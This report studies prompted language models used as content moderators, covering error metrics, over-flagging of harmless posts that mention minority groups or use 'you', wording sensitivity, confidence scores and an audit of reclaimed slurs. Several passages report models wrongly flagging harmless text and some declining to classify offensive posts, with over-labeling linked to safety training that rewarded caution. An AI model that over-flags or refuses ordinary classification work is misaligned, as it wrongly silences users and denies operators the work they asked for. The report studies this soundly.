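# Biases and instabilities of prompted language models as content moderators

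## What a prompted moderator is and how its errors are counted

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules and deciding what stays up. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do part of this work. An operator gives the model a written policy and a text, and asks whether the text breaks the policy. A general-purpose model that gets its rules this way, without training for the task, is called a prompted moderator. The instructions and definitions it receives are its policy prompt.

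Researchers have documented several errors that prompted moderators make. They mark harmless text as hateful or unsafe (over-flagging), often because it mentions a minority group or uses African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning can change the verdict. Some models decline to classify a text because it is offensive, and some give different answers when asked the same thing twice.

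Platforms are giving more moderation work to AI. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Meta built the new tools on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta aims to have AI do more than 90% of review work for some content formats by the end of the year. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, hopes for fewer wrongful removals and less psychological harm to human reviewers, but its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) also lists bias among the well-known risks, along with trouble with sarcasm,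 humor and coded language.

### One moderation call

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) breaks a moderation call into four parts: the guidelines, the type of judgment wanted, the conversation to judge, and the output format. The guidelines are numbered categories, each with a description of what is and isn't allowed. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and an AI agent tells the user to steal one from the zoo. The correct output is "safe" if the model is judging the user's message. If it is judging the agent's reply, it should output "unsafe", followed by a second line with the code for criminal planning.

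The operator can simply take the verdict from the generated words. But a language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. Those probabilities carry more information than the word that comes out. The ShieldGemma Team at Google, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), used a prompt that states one rule, supplies the text, asks whether the text violates the rule, and requires an answer starting with "Yes" or "No". The team then computed a score:

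score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood of the token. Raising T above 1 narrows the difference between the two answers, and α pulls the score towards one half. With the team's test settings, T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the share of "Yes" in the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model puts 0.6 on "Yes" and 0.2 on "No", the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this post, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would not. The method also works on a general model if its provider exposes the probabilities. The team scored GPT-4 this way, using the log probability of its first token.

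Many calls also ask for written reasoning. In the ShieldGemma prompt, the explanation comes after the "Yes" or "No", too late to affect the verdict. The two open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard moderation models instead take a policy and a text, generate a chain of reasoning, and then give a decision (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025).

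### Classifiers, guard models and prompted moderators

Older automated moderation relied on classifiers trained on thousands of examples that people had labeled under a policy. Such a classifier learns whatever separates the flagged examples from the rest. In OpenAI's words, it "never actually sees the safety policy", so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. The classifier can also pick up any prejudice in the labels.

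A guard model is a language model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, for moderation. Meta made Llama Guard by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labeled prompts and responses. Llama Guard still takes its categories in the prompt. To train it to use only those categories, Inan and colleagues took some training examples, deleted every category that the text violated, and changed the correct answer to "safe".

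A guard model differs from a prompted moderator in its training, since both may receive a policy prompt. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a developer writes, so it counts as a guard model in this report. Meta's new system is probably closer to a guard model too. According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), the company switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions.

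Comparing these systems requires converting their outputs to common labels. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested guard models and general models on slurs that members of the targeted group sometimes use with pride. The general models could answer "reclaimed" or "derogatory" directly. For Llama Guard 3, the researchers counted "unsafe" as derogatory, and for ShieldGemma they counted any score above 0.5. These choices are reasonable, but some of the measured error may come from the conversion.

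### Why platforms turned to prompts

Prompted moderators are attractive because a person can edit the policy they apply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes a procedure for doing this. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using only the guideline. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the wording, revise the guideline and repeat. OpenAI said this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. To handle large volumes, a company could then use GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model.

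OpenAI warned in the announcement that the model's judgments are vulnerable to "undesired biases" from training, so humans should stay involved and check the results. Semafor reported at the time that OpenAI had also found the technique beat lightly trained moderators but not experienced ones. In *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, Boicel (2024) thought the technology was not ready for commercial use. When Boicel typed a Malcolm X quotation containing a slur into GPT-4, it returned only a content warning, but it gave an explanation when shown a screenshot of the same quotation. These tests were informal chat sessions, mostly without a written moderation policy, so they are only loosely relevant to OpenAI's procedure.

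*Policy-as-Prompt*, by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), gave the approach its name. The researchers, all at Spotify, also tested how much the form of a policy matters. They had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 playlist requests, already labeled by moderators, into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". Then they rewrote the policy text while keeping its meaning nearly the same. Accuracy was 78.90% with altered punctuation and 78.97% with more concise wording, which is no real difference. But the two versions gave different verdicts on some of the same requests, which a comparison of accuracy alone would miss.

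In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) accept that editing a sentence is easier than retraining a model, but deny that the sentence then governs the model's behavior. A policy prompt ranks below the model developer's own instructions, which the platform may not control. The paper argues this without an experiment of its own. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over every post is slow and expensive. Its internal system uses small classifiers to select content for closer review.

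Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is the best-known of the older classifiers. It has provided toxicity scores between 0 and 1 for free since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day, citing advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no help with migration.

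Perspective also had serious faults. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, and criticized Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard test set with a later version, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 49%. Prompted moderators don't obviously fix this, since, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, people version prompts no more carefully than they versioned models.

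### Counting the errors

In March, Meta said its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while cutting "the rate of mistakes" by more than 60%. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often removed posts it should have left alone. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both sides could be right, because a "rate of mistakes" might be the share of harmless posts that the system removes or the share of removals that are wrong, and the two can differ greatly.

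Take 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the rules. A moderator catches 180 of the 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the moderator flags, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that it passes, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, here 180 of 670, or 27%. Nearly three out of four flagged posts are therefore harmless, even though the moderator flags only 5% of harmless posts.

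The cause is the base rate, the share of posts that break the rules. Harmless posts outnumber rule-breaking ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false flags. On a test set that is half rule-breaking and half harmless, the same moderator would have a precision of about 95%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform where violations are rare.

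Overall accuracy is worse than useless here. The moderator gets 94.9% of posts right, but one that never flagged anything would get 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two labelers would reach if each kept their overall proportion of flags but assigned them at random. In the example that is 0.067 × 0.02 + 0.933 × 0.98, or about 0.916, and kappa is (0.949 − 0.916)/(1 − 0.916), about 0.40. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the moderator that flags nothing gets 0. Kappa is also useful when nobody knows the right answer, for instance to compare two human annotators or two runs of one model.

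Suppose one group of speakers writes 2,000 of the 10,000 posts and breaks the rules at the same rate as everyone else, but the moderator's false positive rate for them is 10% instead of 5%.

| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts caught | 36 of 40 | 144 of 160 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 196 of 1,960 | 392 of 7,840 |
| Precision | 16% | 27% |

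The group writes a fifth of the posts but receives a third of the wrongful flags. The platform's overall false positive rate has only risen from 5% to 6%, which few people would notice in a quarterly report. An average like Meta's 13% can't rule out such a gap. False negative rates can also differ, when a moderator misses more of the abuse aimed at one group than at another, so an audit needs both rates for each group.

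### Matched pairs, bias and noise

Comparing rates between groups can mislead because real posts by different people differ in content as well as in dialect or identity. One group may have been arguing about more sensitive subjects, for example. Matched pairs avoid this problem. Each pair consists of two texts that differ only in dialect, or only in the group they name, so a difference in verdict has few other possible causes.

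*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists an early pair of toxicity scores from Perspective. In August 2017, the tool gave "I am a man" 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42, though it had improved a great deal by the time the paper came out. Both scores are below 0.7, a threshold that researchers commonly used, so both sentences would have received the same verdict. The same gap could have changed the verdict on a ruder comment that already scored closer to the threshold.

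Developers also build such pairs for training. For *ShieldGemma*, a language model swapped one identity term for another, people discarded the bad results, and each new sentence kept the original's label. This assumes the swap doesn't change how harmful the sentence is. That is often true, but some insults work only against one group, and in those cases the two sentences shouldn't share a label.

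Testing a pair of sentences once proves little, because language models often pick their words partly at random and the two verdicts might have differed even for identical sentences. Random variation goes in both directions, so repetition reduces it, but repetition can worsen a bias that always goes in the same direction. If a moderator wrongly flags a harmless sentence on 20% of independent runs, taking the majority of five runs cuts the error to about 6%. If it flags the African American English version on 80% of runs, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time.

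Some models consistently label too much text as abusive, or too little. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Zhang (2025) on models that are now old. Across datasets and prompts, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labeled too little text as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labeled too much. Zhang attributed the over-labeling to safety training that rewarded caution. If the model outputs scores, an operator can offset a general bias by moving the threshold, but this won't close a gap between groups, because the same threshold applies to both groups.

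Wording effects like the ones at Spotify fall somewhere in between. They may look like noise across many possible prompts, but a platform deploys only one, so a user whose harmless post it flags gets the same error every time.

The same verdicts can serve as labels or rewards for another model's replies during training. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers trained models on Perspective's labels and then used its scores to evaluate those models, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes scored well for repeating them.

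## Harmless statements that mention minority groups

Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data. Their classifier, built at Jigsaw, was trained on 127,820 Wikipedia talk page comments that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58).

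A classifier trained on such data makes fewer mistakes if it counts the word "gay" as evidence of abuse. This association is spurious because the word is correlated with the toxic label in the training data but doesn't make a comment toxic. The data had too few harmless uses of the word to correct the classifier. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a short sentence containing "gay" resembled them in both length and wording.

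To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless ("I am ..."), and compared the error rates for each term. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the worst-affected terms. The differences in false positive rate between terms shrank by 29% in total, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't help, so the benefit came from the harmless uses of those words.

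Trained detectors still flag harmless statements that mention minority groups. In tests reported in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. A typical wrongly flagged text began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight."

### Three models and five prompts

An operator who prompts a general model can't rebalance its training data, and the model may have picked up similar associations from ordinary text or from safety training. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) looked for such associations in three models that are now old: the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models had to detect implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words. The researchers drew 1,200 texts from the Latent Hatred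 dataset, 1,200 from SBIC and 260 from ToxiGen, leaving out texts with profanity and keeping equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones.

Every prompt included six solved examples and asked for the verdict in one of five formats. The model had to answer yes or no, choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", fill a blank with "hateful" or "neutral", answer and then explain, or answer and then name the target. None of the prompts defined hate speech, so the models had no written policy to apply.

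Zhang and colleagues reported precision and recall, and took recall far above precision as a sign of over-flagging. Both measures have the number of correct flags as their numerator, so recall divided by precision equals the number of flagged texts divided by the number of hateful texts. If this ratio is above 1, the moderator flags more texts than there are hateful ones, and the surplus must be harmless.

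With the fill-in-the-blank prompt, Llama 2 had a recall of 93% and a precision of 60% on Latent Hatred. Out of 600 hateful texts it caught about 555. But it flagged about 933 texts in all, so some 378 of the 600 harmless ones were among them, a false positive rate of 63%. When the two classes are equal in size, the general formula is:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Applied to the published figures for Latent Hatred, it gives these approximate false positive rates:

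| Answer format | Llama 2 | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 46% | 61% | 20% |
| A or B | 43% | 93% | 32% |
| Fill in the blank | 63% | 99% | 25% |
| Answer, then explain | 33% | 51% | 26% |
| Answer, then name the target | 56% | 53% | 22% |

The gap between recall and precision reached 33 percentage points for Llama 2 and 50 for Mixtral. GPT-3.5 was much better balanced, with recall usually a little below precision, but it still flagged between a fifth and a third of the harmless texts. Its recall and precision were close because it missed a similar number of hateful texts.

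F1, a common score that averages precision and recall, would have been misleading here. Llama 2 got its highest F1 on Latent Hatred with the fill-in-the-blank prompt, which was also its worst prompt for harmless texts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the false flags to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. Their example is a news item, "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime against black women and expresses no hatred of them. The models did much better on ToxiGen, where GPT-3.5 made no false flags and the other two had false-flag rates below 23%. The researchers say this is because ToxiGen's harmless texts are easier. Some mention a group without a sensitive topic, such as a sentence about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century. Others mention no group, such as one about the relief of confiding in someone. If the researchers are right, the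 errors came from a group's name appearing next to words like "vandals" and "target", and the name alone wasn't enough to cause one.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The datasets differ in many ways besides sensitive topics, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Some of Mixtral's errors also seem to come from the answer format. When asked to answer A or B, it labeled every SBIC text hateful, but on ToxiGen it labeled only 16% of the hateful texts and none of the harmless ones as hateful. A preference for one letter, perhaps caused by the examples in the prompt, would explain this better than sensitivity to mentions of minorities.

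### Confidence scores that don't find the errors

Over-flagging would do less damage if confidence scores showed which verdicts were doubtful, because people could then review those posts. Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of score. Stated confidence was a percentage the model gave along with its answer. Vote-based confidence was the share of runs that agreed when the model was run several times with different prompts or examples. Probability-based confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

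They compared the scores by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A score no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On Latent Hatred, stated confidence got 0.50 to 0.58, votes 0.53 to 0.59 and probabilities 0.64 to 0.67. Probabilities got 0.89 to 0.96 on ToxiGen, but there were few errors to find there.

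The scores stayed in a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 usually stated a confidence between 70% and 80%, while votes were mostly above 90%. The examples in the prompt included made-up confidences of 60%, 70% and 90%, which may have shifted the stated scores towards that range.

A model whose confidence stays within a narrow range can look well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy on average. Mixtral's probabilities on Latent Hatred were mostly between 50% and 70%, and their average was close to its accuracy of 61%. But if a moderator is 61% confident about every post, reviewers can't use its confidence to decide which posts to check.

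Newer results are better but uneven. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that six open general models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the error in their confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but did not change the verdicts or the order of the scores. Sending the least confident half of the items to people helped more. On the remaining half, Gemma 2 9B had an error rate of 8%, down from 17% on the full set, while OLMo 2 7B still had an error rate of 25%.

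### What the models associate with toxicity

Words other than group names might explain the false flags. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, first checked profanity, slurs and insults. They collected comments that human raters had considered harmless, used GPT-4o-mini to separate those with offensive words from the rest, and asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic. On news comments from the Civil Comments dataset, GPT-4o flagged 49% of the harmless comments with offensive words and 6% of those without. But comments without offensive words were so much more common that they made up 70% of the false flags. Across three datasets and two ways of asking, that share ranged from 15% to 70%.

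When asked to explain these errors, the models produced only stock phrases about belittling people, so the researchers questioned them indirectly. For each of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, they collected short, harmless comments without offensive words that the model had flagged. They then asked the same model who had probably written each comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone answering another user in a heated forum debate.

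Next they measured how close each comment and its imagined scenario were to a set of topics, by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A topic's amplification index is the share of cases in which the scenario is closer to the topic than the comment is, minus the share in which it is further away. The researchers calculated the index for false flags and again for harmless comments that the model had passed, and subtracted:

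contrast = index for false flags − index for correctly passed comments

A positive contrast means the topic comes up more when the model over-flags. The contrast was largest for debate, conspiracy and politics. It was small for race and gender, and close to zero for the topic "black people" in all three models. In the scenarios for false flags, Republicans also came up more than Democrats, and women more than men, in all three models.

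Wang and colleagues also tested some topics directly, because an imagined scenario isn't a record of how the model reached its verdict. They took 5,000 harmless comments and put a short introduction before each, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:". Compared with a neutral introduction, the Republican one raised the false positive rate of GPT-3.5 from 1.0% to 2.1%, that of Llama 3.1 from 5.6% to 6.6%, and that of GPT-4 from 0.6% to 0.8%. The political setting does affect verdicts, but far too little to account for most of the errors. The researchers didn't try introductions that named a racial or religious group.

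The word "you" may explain more false positives than mentions of minority groups do. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested two newer models on Civil Comments, with the same question and definitions as the crowd raters. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of comments and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27%, compared with 7.6% flagged by a majority of raters. Haiku's false positive rate was 12% for comments without "you" or a related form, and 51% for comments with four or more such words. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

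Several of the false flags in Wang and colleagues' paper also address someone, including "Yes you are" and "Can you read?" Their debate topic and the "you" effect could be the same effect, because people arguing online address each other. But when Yue and Vance rewrote every "you" in a sample of comments, Haiku's false positive rate fell only from 18.8% to 15.8%, so the pronoun is far from the whole explanation.

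### Whether newer models treat groups alike

The best recent evidence on group names comes from Wang and Song (2026), *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. In September 2026, they tested four models from Chinese companies on 421 templates from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. Each template exists in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, they calculated an excess error, which is the group's error rate minus the average for the other six groups on the same sentences.

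Differences in false positives between groups mostly disappeared when the models were compared on identical sentences. GLM-5.3-Flash had seemed to show the old bias because it flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But most of these false flags were on slurs used by members of the group, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical sentences, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, or three or four sentences out of 96.

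The differences between groups were larger for missed hate. Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike but labeled the version about trans people hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably narrow the gap, but it made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants because the definition doesn't list them.

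So the effect that Dixon and colleagues found has probably shrunk a great deal, at least for simple sentences in these four models. All four were at least 95% accurate when hateful and harmless sentences counted equally, so their false positive rates were at most 9%. This rules out the possibility that the rates were equal across groups only because the models often over-flagged every group. However, short templates are easier to classify than a headline about vandals, and Wang and Song didn't test such headlines.

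Older and smaller models can still do badly. In Hu's tests, which combined seven safety datasets, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. Llama and Mistral 7B both flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it had been to come out to one's parents. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 19% of harmful ones. Hu didn't break the results down by group. The 85% rate also applies only to one prompt and one mix of texts. The same Llama model flagged only about 6% of news comments when Wang and colleagues had it rate toxicity from 1 to 5 and counted only high ratings.

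Some prompted moderators instead miss hateful statements. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), models with ordinary prompts caught only 42% to 59% of implicit hate, and results were particularly poor for LGBTQ people and women.

Test sets also contain far more hate than a real platform does. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports that people labelled 540,000 tweets representative of a full day on Twitter and found only 0.29% hateful. To catch most of the hateful tweets, GPT-5.1 had to flag a great many harmless ones. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a moderator with GPT-3.5's yes-or-no results on Latent Hatred would wrongly flag more than 100 tweets for each hateful one it caught. The real ratio would be lower, because most tweets are easier to judge than the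 texts in Latent Hatred.

### Whether the labels are wrong

All of these false positive rates assume that the human labels are right, which is a strong assumption for hate speech. For *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three researchers carefully relabeled a hate speech dataset using the United Nations definition. Their agreement was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. They reached 0.68 on stance and 0.71 on sentiment.

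Some comments labeled harmless are plainly rude. Wang and colleagues' examples of false positives include "Just say no to knuckle dragging hunters in 2016", and many people would agree with GPT-4 Turbo's decision to flag it. Other errors depend on how hate speech is defined. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck sentences that all four models misclassified, and 24 of them attacked individuals or groups that HateCheck's definition doesn't protect. "You are human garbage" isn't hate speech under that definition, but a platform might well want to remove it.

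Labeling errors can't explain all of the false positives, though. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six of the seven datasets without seeing the original labels. Their labels agreed with the original ones at kappas of 0.89 and 0.87, much too high for labeling errors to account for a false positive rate of 85%. Yue and Vance looked only at comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise objectionable. Haiku still flagged 8% of those that didn't contain the word "you" and 43% of those that used it four or more times.

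Raters can miss an insult even when they all agree. In that study, no rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. Haiku flagged it, but not the version that replaced "you" with "they". The edit may have changed the harm, since insulting the person you're talking to can be worse than insulting someone absent, but that explanation doesn't apply to the sentence recommending an article.

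Matched sentences avoid much of the problem of disputed labels, because they only require that both versions deserve the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues had no such pairs, so their exact rates are less certain. Disputed labels could explain much of GPT-3.5's rate of 20% to 32% on Latent Hatred, but could hardly explain Mixtral's 99%.

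## Reclaimed slurs: an audit of eight systems

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use to express pride or closeness. Matched sentences are a good test of whether a moderator treats groups alike, but they help less with reclaimed slurs, because the same sentence can be friendly from one author and abusive from another. The moderator usually knows nothing about the author.

Chance and Chang tested eight systems on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) or the b-word. No system agreed reliably with annotators from the targeted communities. The audit provides good evidence that several of these systems over-flag reclaimed slurs. Its evidence that the systems can't understand reclaimed slurs is weaker, because the annotators and the models were often answering different questions.

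### The posts and the annotators

The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), whose corpus has 100 posts for each of three slurs. Of these 300 posts, 146 are tweets and 141 come from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. The researchers recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, and each annotator chose a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Six people annotated the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts.

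One question, which began "Suppose the author is in-group" (a member of the targeted group), was whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. For the audit, Chance and Chang merged pride and camaraderie into "reclaimed", counted "neither" as "derogatory", and labeled each post by majority vote. About 59% of the posts were labeled reclaimed.

The annotators disagreed a great deal. With the two kinds of reclamation merged, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and -0.03 for the n-word. One annotator's label for an n-word post was therefore almost no help in predicting another's. Interviews with seven annotators suggest some reasons. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as a word that belonged to gay men. Two people read a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment", and only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

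Merging the answers was also a problem because a slur can be both reclaimed and derogatory. Annotators separately judged whether the use was derogatory, without assuming anything about the author. For the n-word, they chose a kind of reclamation in 439 of 600 judgments and called the use derogatory in 276, so they chose both in at least 115. Other posts fit neither label, such as one that uses the f-word as British slang for cigarettes.

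### Getting one label from each system

The four general models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the paper calls WildChat. Each was paired with a system built for moderation. Chance and Chang also ran Perspective as a baseline, and converted everything to the same two labels:

| System | Output | Counted as derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| The four general models | A label, a context and a short reason | The label "derogatory" |
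| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | The same, according to the paper | The label "derogatory" |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | "Safe", or "unsafe" with a category | "Unsafe" |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Probability that the text breaks the policy | Above 0.5 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | "Yes" |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | Identity attack score | 0.7 or more |

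The audit reports written labels and reasons from Omni-Moderation, but the model shouldn't be able to write either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists only flags and scores among its outputs. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores together with a general model's reply, and the written answers may have come from the general model. If so, the "Omni-Moderation" labels are a second set of results from a model like GPT-4o.

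The audit also reports Omni-Moderation's numerical scores, which don't have this problem. The system often gave reclaimed posts high scores for harassment and hate, but gave many derogatory posts containing the b-word hate scores close to zero.

### Agreement and over-flagging

Across the three slurs, Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority vote ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every value was negative, and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04. General models did not consistently outperform the moderation systems. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with a longer prompt that included definitions.

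The poor n-word result is close to what one should expect from the labels. If annotators don't agree on which posts are reclaimed, their majority vote is mostly noise, and even an excellent reader would have a kappa near zero. Chance and Chang acknowledge that annotators disagree, but still conclude that the systems serve Black users worst, which the kappas can't support.

The number of posts flagged is better evidence. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its accuracy was 37%. Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word, nearly always under its hate category. That category covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people, which a friendly use of a slur doesn't do.

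WildGuard's developers designed it to check requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, but the audit tested it on tweets. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job, though it does show how it would perform if a platform used it to screen posts. Chance and Chang chose these systems partly because platforms reuse moderation tools in this way.

How many of the posts should a moderator flag? Chance and colleagues had asked annotators almost exactly this: would they want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech? Annotators answered once supposing an in-group author and once supposing an outsider. The published counts give these shares of "yes" answers:

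| Slur | In-group author | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 24% | 54% |
| F-word | 29% | 56% |
| B-word | 41% | 56% |

The audit didn't use the annotators' answers about whether a post should be reported, though these are closer to a platform's decision than their answers about reclamation. Judged by the answers about reporting, WildGuard flagged far too many posts even if every author was an outsider. Perspective's scores for the n-word also fit these answers much better for outsiders than for in-group authors. The average gap between its score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 for outsiders and 0.42 for in-group authors.

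### What the models knew about the author

The annotators labeled whether a slur was reclaimed assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. The audit's basic prompt, printed in its appendix, includes no information about the author, only questions about whether the slur is "reclaimed" or "derogatory", which context it appears in, and why. A model could therefore read an n-word post exactly as the annotators did, but guess that the author was outside the group and be marked wrong. The reporting figures suggest that this matters, since the same annotators were more than twice as likely to want an n-word post reported when they imagined that an outsider wrote it.

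This affects every result from the basic prompt. It also affects WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which never received any information about authorship.

Chance and Chang's second prompt instructs the model to assume an in-group author. They call the change from the first prompt to the second "steering" and present it as a test of whether definitions help. They ran each post with both prompts, counted the labels that changed, and calculated what share of the changed labels matched the majority vote.

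The second prompt differs from the first in at least four ways. It gives the model the role of an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a content moderation assistant. It tells the model to assume that the author is a member of the community. It defines "reclaimed" and "derogatory", with a reminder that group members can also insult each other. It also defines the eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm and counter speech. Any of these changes could have affected the labels. A third prompt that added only the sentence about the author would have shown how much the definitions contributed.

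### What the longer prompt changed

With the longer prompt, F1 for detecting reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Most posts were reclaimed, so a system that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.74. A model can therefore raise its F1 a good deal just by using that label more often.

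This probably explains part of Gemma 2's improvement. In one of the two conditions, presumably the basic one, it almost never answered "reclaimed". With the longer prompt, more than half of its changed labels were correct for every slur, which Chance and Chang count as better than chance. But if a model switches randomly chosen posts from "derogatory" to "reclaimed", about 59% of the switches will be correct, so that is the proper threshold for a model that mostly moves in this direction. For the n-word, the threshold is higher. Llama 3.1 and WildChat mostly fell below even 50%, so the longer prompt made them worse.

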